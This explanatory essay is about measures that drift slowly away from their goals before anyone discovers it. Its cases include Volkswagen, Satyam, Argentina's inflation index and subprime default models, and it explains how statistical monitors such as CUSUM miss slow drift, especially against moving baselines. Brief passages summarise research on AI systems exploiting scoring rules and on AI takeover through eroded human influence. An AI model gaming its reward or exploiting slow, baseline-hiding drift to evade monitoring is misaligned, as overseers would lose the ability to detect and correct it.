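# Gradual divergence and sudden discovery: when a measure had long stopped tracking its goal before anyone found out

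## What it means to separate the start of a gap from its discovery

People often cannot observe what they care about, so they rely on a number that stands in for it. Parents look at a school's exam results, shareholders at reported profit, and trade unions at the official price index. Such a number can move away from what it stands for over many years, and the people who rely on it may find out in a single day. The failure then looks sudden, even though the gap grew gradually. Other failures do happen overnight. Telling the two apart requires comparing when the gap began with when it was discovered, and this section uses a few terms with fixed meanings to do that.

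### Proxy, target and gap

Suppose a school wants its pupils to know mathematics. That knowledge is the *target*, what people actually want. Nobody can see it directly, so the school board judges by the average mark in a yearly exam and pays a bonus to teachers whose classes do well. The mark is the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in that people or machines earn rewards for raising. Teachers soon find that the questions change little from year to year, so they drill their classes on old papers. The marks do not fall, but pupils cannot answer unfamiliar questions.

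The *gap* is the difference, at a given time, between what the proxy reports and the true state of the target. Write P(t) for the proxy in year t and V(t) for the target on the same scale, and the gap is

G(t) = P(t) − V(t).

In the school, V(t) could be the mark the same pupils would get on questions that nobody had drilled them on. A test made of such questions, set by someone with no stake in the bonus, is a *second measure*, which is a reading of the target that does not depend on the proxy or on the people who gain from it. Nobody can compute the gap without a second measure, even though the gap exists.

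*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people use it as a goal. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimization in AI, examines how the link between proxy and goal changes as candidates score higher on the proxy. If large errors in the proxy are common compared with large differences in real merit, the top scores come mostly from error. In the weak form of the law, the correlation falls to zero and raising the proxy further is useless, as when an extra hour of test drilling teaches students nothing. In the strong form, the correlation turns negative and raising the proxy further does harm, as when the drilling replaces an algebra lesson.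 The gap widens in both cases because students' marks rise while their knowledge stays the same or falls.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarizing earlier research on AI systems that exploit their scoring rules, describes the gap between a proxy and its goal as a property of the proxy that widens with optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer intends. Intent still affects how long a gap lasts, since a fraudster, unlike a well-meaning teacher, works to hide it.

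### Four dates

*Onset* is the date on which the gap first becomes large enough to matter, so it depends on a chosen threshold. *Discovery* is the date on which people able to act learn of the gap, so a pupil noticing that the exam repeats itself does not count. The *detection lag* is the time from onset to discovery. *Reaction* is what people do once they know, such as parents moving their children to another school, depositors running on a bank, or a company withdrawing a product. The *point of no return* is the last date on which discovery would still allow someone to correct the gap.

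The school can no longer help a class once it has left, so discovering the gap the following autumn helps only the pupils who are still there.

Kokotajlo makes the same distinction about AI takeover in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, dating it to the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI system visibly holds power. In one example, AI is not yet very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo grants that people may lose their influence over several years instead of on one day. A single date is then a convenient simplification, much as it is for a school whose ten classes leave in ten different summers.

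### One fall, two histories

Suppose the school's average mark stays at 80 out of 100 for ten years, while what the pupils know slips by 3 points a year. A gap that grows in small steps, with no single break, is called *drift*. Throughout those years, a nearby college gives the school's leavers its own entrance test and files the results unread. In year ten, a new head teacher opens the file and sees that the latest average is 50. The school's published figure falls by 30 points in a day.

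The file also contains the marks for every earlier year, starting with 80, 77 and 74 and ending at 50. The school can use them to issue a *restatement*, a set of corrected figures for past years that lets anyone trace how the gap changed. The corrected figures fall steadily, never by more than 3 points in a year.

In a different version of the story, pupils really do know their mathematics for nine years. In year ten the experienced teachers all leave, and their replacements get hold of the exam paper in advance.

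| Year | Published mark | True mark, slow decline | True mark, sudden decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| 9 | 80 | 53 | 80 |
| 10, before discovery | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 10, after discovery | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The published figures fit both histories equally well, so telling them apart requires a second measure that covers the earlier years. The size of the fall doesn't distinguish them either. Under the slow decline, it equals 3 points multiplied by the number of years before anyone looked, so a discovery in year two would have revealed a fall of only 6 points.

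If the board considers a 6-point gap worth acting on, onset in the slow history is year two and the detection lag is eight years. In the sudden history, the lag is less than a year. The harm also differs. In the slow history, the shortfalls of each leaving class add up to 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45 points by year five and 165 by year ten. Discovering the gap in year five instead of year ten would have avoided nearly three quarters of the total.

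Someone who calls this a "sudden failure" might mean that the pupils' knowledge collapsed suddenly (onset), that the news broke suddenly (discovery), or that parents pulled their children out within a week (reaction). In the slow history, only the discovery and the reaction were sudden.

### Four cases

Real cases fall into all four combinations of gradual or abrupt divergence with prompt or late discovery.

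The gap in Volkswagen's diesel cars began abruptly but was discovered late. The company installed software that recognized an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Each car had the full gap between test and road emissions from the day it left the factory. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), traces the software back to cars of model year 2009, but the agency issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Even after the EPA discovered the gap, it did not immediately learn when the gap had begun. Its notice of 2 November 2015 alleged violations in larger 3.0-litre engines from model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen officials did not tell the agency until 19 November that all the company's American 3.0-litre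 diesels since 2009 had the software.

Argentina's official price index went wrong more gradually, and people found out almost immediately. The government intervened in the national statistics office in 2007. By August of that year, MercoPress (2007), a South American news agency, was reporting private estimates of 15 to 20% inflation alongside the official 8.6%. Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, put average annual inflation between 2007 and 2011 at 8.5% on the official index and 20.1% on an index built from prices on retailers' websites. At those rates, goods that cost 100 pesos at the start would cost 139 pesos after four years by the official index and 208 by the online one. Low inflation is the flattering result here, so G(t) is negative and its size is what matters. The online index was a sound second measure. When Cavallo (2013) applied the method to Brazil, Chile,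 Colombia and Venezuela, the results were close to official inflation in all four. Cavallo dates the deception in Argentina from 2007 to 2015, so it continued for years after people found out.

The energy company Enron is a case of gradual divergence and late discovery. American regulators allowed it to mark long-term contracts to market, which means booking a contract's expected profit at an estimated market value long before the money arrives. Reported profit could therefore move away from real profit one deal at a time. The economist John Kay (2015) recalls that the Enron executive Jeff Skilling drank champagne when the regulators agreed, and writes that shareholders and creditors paid for it but would not know that until ten years later.

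The failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 was abrupt in every sense, with faulty software running up losses of more than $400 million in under an hour.

| | Prompt discovery | Late discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual divergence** | Argentina's price index: the gap in the price level grew every year from 2007, and private estimates contradicted the official rate within months | Enron: expected profits entered the accounts deal by deal, and investors learned the truth about ten years later |
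| **Abrupt divergence** | Knight Capital: the software failed and the losses appeared on the same morning | Volkswagen: cars had the cheating software from model year 2009, and the EPA issued its notice in 2015 |

Whether the divergence in each row counts as gradual or abrupt depends on which quantity one follows, so any such description has to name the quantity. Argentina's reported inflation rate became inaccurate within months, while the error in the price level accumulated. Volkswagen's gap per car was constant, but the total excess pollution grew with every car sold.

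### Galbraith's bezzle

In *The Great Crash, 1929*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that embezzlement is the only form of larceny with a time parameter, meaning that weeks, months or years may pass between the crime and its discovery. During that time the embezzler has the money and the victim feels no loss, so together they feel richer than they are. At any moment, a country's businesses and banks contain some amount of undiscovered embezzlement, which Galbraith called the *bezzle*.

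The size of the bezzle depends on how much people steal and how long each stolen dollar goes unnoticed. If embezzlers take $1 million a month and the average dollar goes unnoticed for 12 months, the bezzle settles at $12 million. If theft rises to $1.5 million a month and the delay to 18 months, it settles at $27 million. Galbraith thought that a boom increases both, because money is plentiful and people are trusting. In a depression, he thought, owners and auditors go through the books with suspicion, and the bezzle shrinks. Credit Writedowns' *Quote of the day* reprinted Galbraith's passage on the bezzle during the slump after the 2008 financial crisis, on the day news broke of the fraud at the Indian software company Satyam.

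Galbraith's explanation depends on people becoming less careful. Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, found a similar pattern in a model where everyone is rational. Investors see a noisy public report on each firm and can pay to investigate further. In poor or middling times they investigate even firms that report well, so a bad firm gains little by faking a good report. In good times a good report confirms what investors already believe, so they don't pay to investigate, and faking one becomes worthwhile. When the economy turns down, the number of bad firms jumps while investors still trust good reports, so fraud peaks just as the boom ends.

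The model differs from Galbraith's account at the very top of a boom, when investors are optimistic enough to fund a firm despite a bad report, so a bad firm has no need to lie. Povel and colleagues find support in the 1990s. Investigators uncovered prominent frauds at telecom companies such as WorldCom and Qwest but few at internet companies, about which investors were even more optimistic. But this evidence covers only discovered frauds, and lax scrutiny of internet companies would also have left more of their frauds undiscovered. Later evidence supports the model's main point. Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* describes a study of companies' first share offerings, which found that monitoring by investors does not prevent fraud when they are optimistic about an industry.

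Fraud examiners now measure Galbraith's time parameter, the delay between a fraud's start and its discovery. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for, and it necessarily leaves out frauds that nobody has discovered. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were discovered within six months, with a median loss of $40,000, while the 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. Falsified financial statements, the type of fraud closest to a manipulated proxy, lasted a median of 24 months. The delay does not explain all of the difference in losses, because owners and executives steal faster than ordinary employees and also go undetected for longer (23 months against 8).

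### Losses without a crime

Charles Munger, the business partner of the investor Warren Buffett, extended the idea in a talk to American charitable foundations on 10 November 2000. In *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, Munger reasons that the bezzle cannot grow very large because somebody is almost sure to discover a massive theft. He used the word "febezzle", short for "functional equivalent of bezzle", for something that has the same effect without that limit. Suppose a foundation wastes 3% of its assets every year on unnecessary investment costs while share prices are rising strongly. The foundation still feels richer, and the managers who collect the 3% believe they have earned it. An auditor would find no money missing, but after ten years the portfolio is about 26% smaller than it would have been without the waste.

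The 3% was Munger's round figure rather than a measurement. He thought it was too low in many cases, citing a study in which the typical mutual fund investor gained 7.25% a year over 15 years while the average stock fund gained 12.8%.

Kay reads Munger's point broadly, so that mistake or self-delusion is enough to create such wealth. The owner of a fake Rembrandt enjoys it until a critic exposes the forgery, and holders of internet shares in the late 1990s felt rich until prices fell. The shares are a weaker example because, while an expert can establish that the painting was always a fake, the true worth of an internet company in 1999 was a matter of opinion, and a shareholder who sold that year kept the money. For a bubble, people estimate V(t) in hindsight, and any onset date they derive from it is just as uncertain.

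Distinguishing when a gap starts from when it is discovered matters for AI because some researchers, including Paul Christiano in the 2019 essay "What failure looks like", expect AI systems to make society's measures diverge slowly from human intentions. Others reply that people would notice, but this is reassuring only if they would notice while the gap could still be corrected.

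## How hidden gaps grow

Hiding a gap usually makes it bigger. Managers who overstate this year's profit begin the next year with the same weak business and a published profit it never earned. To show growth, they have to report an even higher profit.

### The arithmetic of concealment

Suppose a company earns a true profit of 100 every year. Its investors expect profit to rise by 10% a year, and the managers decide to report what investors expect. In the first year they report 110, so they invent 10. In the second year investors want 10% more than 110, so the managers report 121 and invent 21.

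| Year | True profit | Reported profit | Invented that year | Fictitious assets so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 121 | 21 | 31 |
| 3 | 100 | 133 | 33 | 64 |
| 4 | 100 | 146 | 46 | 111 |
| 5 | 100 | 161 | 61 | 172 |

The invented part grows even though the business never gets worse, because the managers must repeat all of last year's invention before they can add this year's growth. In year n, the invented part is 100 × (1.1ⁿ − 1).

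The last column grows even faster. Reported profit has to appear on the balance sheet, usually as cash or as money that customers owe. If the profit is fictitious then so is the asset, and it stays in the books after the year ends. An auditor who counted the cash in year five would find 172 missing, although the managers invented only 61 of profit that year. In year ten the managers would invent 159, and the missing assets would total 753, more than four times as much as in year five.

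Stopping is also difficult. If the managers reported year six truthfully, profit would appear to fall 38%, from 161 to 100, though the business hadn't changed. They would still have to explain the missing 172 in assets. Freezing reported profit at 161 wouldn't help much, because it would add another 61 of fictitious assets every year.

Many managers book profit early rather than invent it, for instance by recording a January sale in December. The yearly amounts escalate faster this way, even though the practice seems milder. If the company borrows 10 from year two, it has only 90 left to report that year, so it must borrow 31 from year three to reach 121. It then borrows 64 in year three, 111 in year four, which is more than the whole of the next year's true profit, and 172 in year five. The amounts grow this quickly because each year's borrowing has to cover all of the previous year's borrowing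 plus the new gap between true and reported profit.

A good year can remove the need to keep overstating profit. If true profit had jumped to 121 in year two, the managers could have stopped after inventing 10 of profit once, and quite possibly nobody would ever have known. Someone who expects good years ahead may therefore think a small overstatement carries little risk.

### Satyam

On 7 January 2009, B. Ramalinga Raju, the founder and chairman of Satyam Computer Services, an Indian software company with 53,000 employees, confessed in a letter to the board that the company's books overstated its profit. He wrote that the discrepancy had started as "a marginal gap between actual operating profit" and the profit in the books, and had "continued to grow over the years" until it reached "unmanageable proportions". He compared his position to "riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without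 being eaten". Raju and the other founding shareholders owned little of the company, so he feared that poor results would invite a takeover and that the new owners would find the gap.

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), then reconstructed the accounts. SEBI's *Order in the matter of Satyam Computer Services Ltd* (2014) reproduces Raju's letter and compares the books with what the banks confirmed. Investigators also identified 7,561 fake invoices and subtracted them from each quarter's published sales. All amounts in the table are in billions of rupees.

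| Year to March | Published operating profit | Without fake invoices | Published margin | Corrected margin | Missing from the banks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 27% | 21% | 17.2 |
| 2005 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 26% | 18% | 21.2 |
| 2006 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 26% | 13% | 27.5 |
| 2007 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 25% | 15% | 36.2 |
| 2008 | 18.3 | 0.9 | 22% | 1% | 41.2 |
| April–September 2008 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 25% | 3% | 50.4 |

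The published accounts showed profit growing by about 27% a year and a margin that hardly moved, while the corrected margin fell from 21% to 3%. Most of the apparent recovery in the year to March 2007 comes from 27 invoices, worth $58 million, that the fraudsters issued to seven customers who did not exist. The corrected figures in the table do not subtract these invoices. Subtracting them too lowers that year's margin to about 11%.

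In the arithmetic example, true profit stays at 100. At Satyam, the concealment lowered true profit while reported profit rose, which widened the gap further. Raju explained that the company had to carry extra staff and assets to make its claimed sales believable, which raised its costs. For example, a Satyam manager organised nine sub-teams to build a product for managing digital music and video rights, and a man who signed himself John Elite, of Cellnet Inc., emailed comments on their progress. Investigators found no sign of the company at its London address.

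Satyam also had to support each false entry with others. A fake invoice looks suspicious if the customer never pays, so every month someone forged a bank statement showing extra receipts, while the bank kept sending the true statements every day. The books showed 33.2 billion rupees in fixed deposits at five banks, but the banks confirmed only 0.1 billion. Deposits should earn interest, so Satyam recorded interest on money it did not have. This fictitious interest stood at 0.2 billion rupees in March 2003 and 3.8 billion in September 2008.

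In December 2008, Raju made his last attempt to close the gap by having Satyam try to buy Maytas Properties and Maytas Infra, two property and construction companies run by his family. Satyam would have recorded a payment from its imaginary cash and received real assets, and Raju hoped to put off the actual payment. Investors objected and the deal collapsed. Lenders who held the founders' shares as security then sold most of them. On 18 December the company said it would consider buying back its own shares, which it could not afford, and the price rose 8% to 169.5 rupees. On the day of the confession, the shares lost more than three quarters of their value and closed near 40 rupees.

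According to the letter, 50.4 billion rupees (about $1 billion) of the 53.6 billion in cash shown in the accounts for 30 September 2008 did not exist. Fictitious interest, overstated customer debts and unrecorded loans bring the total gap to 71.4 billion. Rediff's *Satyam scam* (2014) gives a total of 123 billion, based on SEBI's findings. But SEBI's components reach that total only if you add five years of fake revenue to the fake bank balances that the revenue had produced, which counts much of the fraud twice. The 71.4 billion figure is the better measure of the gap at discovery.

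The Quint's *Satyam Raju's 2009 Letter of Confession* reports that Raju later claimed the letter was a forgery, but other records support its figures. The letter says revenue was overstated by 5.88 billion rupees in the quarter to September 2008, and the fake invoices SEBI found for that quarter total 5.89 billion. The banks' own confirmations show the same 50.4 billion missing.

### How often it begins with optimism

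Many misstatements seem to start as small liberties that get out of hand. Raju's word "marginal" suggests that his did too, but that is a convenient claim for a fraudster, and optimism is a poor explanation for forged bank statements. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, studied 49 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had disciplined over their accounts between 1996 and 2003. They each read all the SEC's enforcement notices and sorted the companies by motive. They classed 13 cases as fraud, because the SEC said that personal gain was the main motive and made at least one executive hand back money. They classed the other 36, or 73%, as misreporting, because the executives mostly wanted to meet a budget or a forecast, or to support the share price before raising money.

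They then used corrected accounts to work out what each company had really earned, and compared the 36 misreporting companies with others of similar size in the same industries. True income fell by a median of 38% in the first year of misstatement, against 31% at the comparison companies over the same period, a difference that was not significant. The misreporting companies had therefore had a bad year much like their peers', but their managers reported as if it weren't happening. The median misstatement then grew by 18% in the second year and by another 26% in the third. One would expect such growth if managers had to cover the previous year's overstatement and add to it, though it is much slower than in the arithmetic example, where the invented part more than doubles in year two.

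In the 13 frauds, by contrast, the misstatements did not grow steadily. The companies' true income fell by a median of 143% in the first year, turning profits into losses, and then roughly levelled off. The executives appear to have started with a large lie and kept it going even after business improved. Satyam fits neither group neatly, since it invented customers as the frauds did, but its misstatements grew as they did at the misreporting companies.

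Schrand and Zechman hold that the misstatements the SEC pursued were intentional in all 49 cases, including the 36 in which the first step might have been an honest but overly optimistic estimate, or a small deliberate overstatement by a manager who expected next year's profit to cover it. They infer how those 36 began from the pattern of the numbers and the motives in the SEC's notices, but we can't tell from either what a manager believed at the time. The third-year figure is based on few companies, because many of the misstatements ended sooner.

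The evidence that overconfidence explains the first step is mixed. Executives at the misreporting companies had less performance-related pay than their counterparts, which some economic models associate with mild overconfidence, and their companies kept hiring while results declined. Education and gender, also tested as indicators, made no clear difference. Larger samples gave more support. Among 92 computer hardware and software companies, eight of which the SEC had disciplined, those whose executives scored higher for overconfidence were more likely to have faced enforcement. A sample covering all industries from 1989 to 2001 gave a similar result. These findings all concern companies that the SEC caught. Managers whose optimism proved justified had no later shortfall to cover, so they are probably missing from the data.

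### Growth without a lie

Gaps can grow just as steadily when nobody falsifies anything. In the early 2000s, American lenders and investors used statistical models to predict how many home buyers would default. The models relied on recorded data about each borrower, chiefly a credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Loan officers used to know more than this. An officer might learn in conversation that an applicant was about to lose a job, or notice that an appraiser had exaggerated the value of the house.

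That extra knowledge took time and money to collect, and a lender had good reason to spend both when it would bear the loss. Securitization, the bundling of loans for sale to investors, weakened that reason. Investors could check a credit score but not a loan officer's impression, so a careful lender got no better price than a careless one. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that lenders therefore came to favour loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported ones suggested a weaker borrower.

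The January 2009 draft of the paper uses about 2.9 million subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold on rose from about 30% to almost 85%. The economists fitted a standard default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was still fairly low. They then used the model, unchanged, to predict how many later borrowers would default within two years. The predicted default rate is the actual rate minus the model's average error.

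| Loans issued in | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The first three rows are the most instructive. Actual defaults fell by about a quarter between the loans of 2001 and those of 2003, so an investor who watched only the default rate would have seen improvement. But borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 637, and given that rise the model predicted a much larger fall in defaults. The proxy was improving faster than the target, which was visible only by comparing the two.

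Credit scores and loan sizes explained 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues read this as a sign that the rates no longer reflected anything else a loan officer might know. The change could easily have been taken for progress, since lenders seemed to be pricing risk more consistently.

Falling house prices explain a good deal of the error on later loans, but they cannot explain the early errors. National house prices did not drop below their level of two years before until August 2007, too late to affect the first two years of any loan issued by 2004. When the economists gave the model the actual future path of house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known, and refitted it every year on all earlier loans, about half the error remained. Errors were also larger where a loan officer's judgement should matter more. Among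 loans issued in 2006, the error of the annually refitted models was 20.1 points for borrowers who had supplied little documentation and 9.8 points for those who had documented their income and assets. When the economists tested the method on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the average error was about one point and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

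*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) casts doubt on securitization as the whole explanation. The study examined millions of mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016. The kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished after 2008, yet default models, including machine-learning models, still performed badly on loans from years other than those used to fit them. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to a changing economy, in which borrowers with the same credit score or loan size face different changes in incomes and house prices in different years. The gap still widened from 2001 to 2006, but their result weakens the case that lenders' incentives caused all of the widening. The comparison between well and poorly documented loans is better evidence that incentives caused some of it, because both kinds of borrower mostly lived in the same areas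 and faced the same economy.

### The laboratory and the road

European carmakers produced a similar gap in fuel consumption. The European Union regulates the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars according to a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, collected fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines, eventually for more than a million cars, and compared them with the test results. It published regular reports from 2013, with figures going back to 2001. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and cars new in 2015 emitted about 42% more.

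Most of this gap arose without illegal software. The old test procedure gave carmakers plenty of freedom in preparing a car, including its tyres and declared weight, and they learned to use more of that freedom each year. The gap widened faster after the EU adopted binding emission targets in 2009, with fines for missing them. Officially, average emissions of new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, or roughly 30%. Adjusting both figures for the ICCT's gap in each year gives about 184 and 170, a fall of only 8%.

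The EU brought in a more realistic test from 2017, and the gap shrank but then started growing again. The ICCT found a gap of about 8% for German cars new in 2018 and about 14% for those new in 2022. New cars now also carry meters that record the fuel they burn, which provide a second official measure. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted about 24% more than their official value and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted around three and a half times their official value, mainly because owners charged them less often than the test assumes.

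Volkswagen's cheating software, by contrast, created its gap all at once. Unlike Raju, who had to beat his own false figures, the company didn't have to enlarge its deception each year to keep it working. The deception still stayed hidden for years, so how long a gap was concealed is weak evidence of how it began.

### Putting a date on the onset

None of the slow cases has a clear start date. Investigators have to reconstruct how the gap grew and then decide how large it had to be to count. The date they arrive at can shift by years depending on which record they use.

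The date when Satyam's accounts became seriously wrong depends on the measure and threshold used. Fake invoices made up 8% of published sales in the year to March 2004 and passed 10% only in the year to March 2006, so a threshold of 10% of sales puts the onset after April 2005. Measured against operating profit, the same invoices were already 31% in the year to March 2004. Bank records show an earlier gap. In March 2001, the first year that SEBI compared, Satyam's main New York account held 56 million rupees, while the books showed 1.26 billion. By March 2003, a month before the first fake invoice on SEBI's list, 14 billion rupees were missing across six banks, so somebody must have invented that money by means that the list doesn't capture. Depending on which onset date is used, the fraud went undetected for between just under four years and nearly eight, and it may have started before 2001.

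The end of the lag is also debatable. The head of internal audit told SEBI that in the spring of 2007 his team found invoices in the ledger that were missing from the invoicing system. The finance department said it was reconciling the two, the auditors lost access to that part of the ledger, and the managing director, Raju's brother, told the head of internal audit to close the matter, which he did. Those invoices were among the 7,561 fakes. Counting this mismatch, which the internal auditors saw but did not understand, as discovery would shorten the lag by more than a year and a half. It seems better not to count it, since no one both willing and able to act yet knew what it meant.

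Mortgages had no false accounts to correct, so the date the gap began is estimated from a model and depends on that model's assumptions. Rajan and colleagues treat 1997 to 2000 as years without a gap. With a threshold of five percentage points, their frozen model puts the onset at the loans of 2003. If the model is refitted each year, the gap reaches the threshold in 2004 for poorly documented loans and in 2005 for well documented ones. Refitting makes a drifting gap look smaller because each new model absorbs part of the drift into its baseline. Some delay was also unavoidable, because the two-year default rate for loans issued in 2003 could not be measured until 2005. Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies that rated mortgage securities, raised its predicted defaults for undocumented loans by about 60% in November 2007, shortly before the panic of 2008.

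The emissions series is easier to date because the ICCT's road data cover the whole period, so nobody has to reconstruct the past from a culprit's files or a model's errors. But the gap was never zero, because no laboratory cycle matches the way people drive. A steady 8% gap would have been harmless if regulators had known about it and allowed for it. The onset is the year when the excess over that ordinary difference became too large to ignore, and reasonable estimates of it can differ by several years. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because drivers who log their fuel may not drive like everyone else. This is one reason the ICCT's recent figures are lower than those from the cars' own meters.

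Volkswagen is the only case in which the gap has a natural start date, the first model year with the software. Even there, the date American regulators first gave for the larger engines was five years too late.

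## Why routine monitoring misses slow change

Accountants audited Satyam every year, and European regulators tested new car models before they could be sold, yet in both cases the gap between reported and actual figures grew for years. Regular checks can catch slow drift, sometimes while it is still small, but only if the people checking can see the gap and compare it with a fixed standard.

### When the monitor can see the gap

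Suppose the school from the first section hires an outside examiner. Every month the examiner gives a few pupils an unfamiliar test and subtracts their average from the published mark. This measures the gap directly but roughly, because so few pupils take the test. Even with no real gap, the readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 points. A single reading of 8 is therefore weak evidence, and each month the examiner has to decide whether the readings so far are noise or a real gap is starting to open.

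Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. An examiner who raises the alarm at the first high reading will keep accusing honest teachers, but waiting for certainty takes a very long time. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the usual compromise, which is to fix a tolerable rate of false alarms and then minimize the average delay in detecting a change.

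One of the earliest tools, the Shewhart chart from factory quality control, raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a limit, often three standard deviations from the mean. It ignores earlier readings, so a small but persistent gap can go undetected for years. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the readings up, a method now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Each month the examiner subtracts a fixed allowance from the reading and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it falls below zero. If the total passes a threshold, the examiner raises the alarm.

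*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies the method to data entering AI systems, gives 0.5σ as a common allowance and 4σ as a common threshold. For the school, those are 5 and 40. Monthly readings of 8, −3, 12, 9, 20, 14 and 17 would bring the total to 3, 0, 7, 11, 26, 35 and 47. The alarm would come in the seventh month, although no single reading came near 30.

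Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, ran CUSUM on simulated data whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after reading 500, a change too small to see in a plot. The alarm came 60 readings later, which was lucky, since the average delay at their setting is in the hundreds of readings. Half the alarm threshold would have caught the change sooner but also caused a false alarm at reading 112.

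### How long a slow drift takes to find

Suppose the gap grows by c points a month, so that after t months it is ct. A reading is evidence of drift to the extent that it is more likely under a gap of ct than under no gap. Statisticians measure this by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the evidence from month t averages

(ct)² / (2σ²).

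There is almost none at first, and then it grows with the square of time. Added up over T months, it comes to about

c²T³ / (6σ²).

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, proved a limit on how quickly any method can work. Let α be the tolerated rate of false alarms per month. When α is small, no method can reliably raise the alarm before the accumulated evidence reaches about ln(1/α), and a version of CUSUM comes close to that limit. Their own worked example is an exponential rise, like the early weeks of an epidemic. For a drift in a straight line, setting the evidence equal to ln(1/α) gives

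T = (6σ² ln(1/α) / c²)^(1/3),

and the gap at detection is cT. The table uses σ = 10 and α = 0.01, which allows about one false alarm every 100 months.

| Drift per month | Months to detection | Gap at detection | Gap added up over those months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 9 | 156 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 6.5 | 212 |
| 0.01 | 302 | 3 | 457 |

A drift ten times slower takes nearly five times as long to detect, but the gap is then less than half as large. The school's pupils were losing 3 points a year, or 0.25 a month. With a monthly outside test, the board would have found out after about three years, when the gap was 9 points, instead of after ten years, when it was 30.

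This is reassuring if the harm depends on how large the gap gets, but less so if the harm builds up over time, as it does when a class leaves school every summer. The last column adds up the gap month by month. By that count, a drift of 0.1 does more than twice as much damage before detection as a drift of 1.

The formula is an approximation that improves as false alarms become rarer, and it assumes that the examiner knows how fast the gap would grow if there were one. A school board could also reasonably doubt an alarm under these settings, because a real drift takes 65 months to show up and a false alarm occurs about every 100 months. But making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay in detecting a real drift by only about 14%.

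Many monitors are not designed to detect drift. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* notes that industrial process control has focused mostly on sudden shifts, although drift is common in practice. Statisticians had studied the problem, though. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared Shewhart, CUSUM and other charts on a process whose average changes at a constant rate.

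### When the baseline moves

The examiner's calculation depends on knowing what the reading is when nothing is wrong, which in the school is zero. Often nobody knows this normal level, or it changes for harmless reasons such as the season. A common solution is to compare each new reading with an average of recent ones.

If the gap between a measure and its goal grows steadily, a baseline averaged from past readings grows with it. When the gap grows by c a month and the baseline readings are τ months old on average, the baseline shows the gap as it was τ months ago, so the visible deviation rises to cτ and stops there. For example, an examiner might compare each month with the average of the past two years, whose readings are about 12 months old on average. If the gap grows by 0.1 a month, the visible deviation levels off at about 1.2 while the gap keeps growing.

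| Months since the drift began | True gap | Baseline | Visible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| 240 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 1.2 |

After twenty years the pupils are 24 points worse than their marks indicate, but the examiner still sees a deviation of only 1.2 in readings that scatter by 10. That is far below the Shewhart limit of 30. It is also below the usual CUSUM allowance of 5, so the CUSUM total keeps returning to zero. Chance runs of high readings will occasionally set off an alarm, but they would do so without any drift. Even a CUSUM tuned to a deviation of 1.2 would need about 640 months to detect it, compared with 65 if the baseline were fixed.

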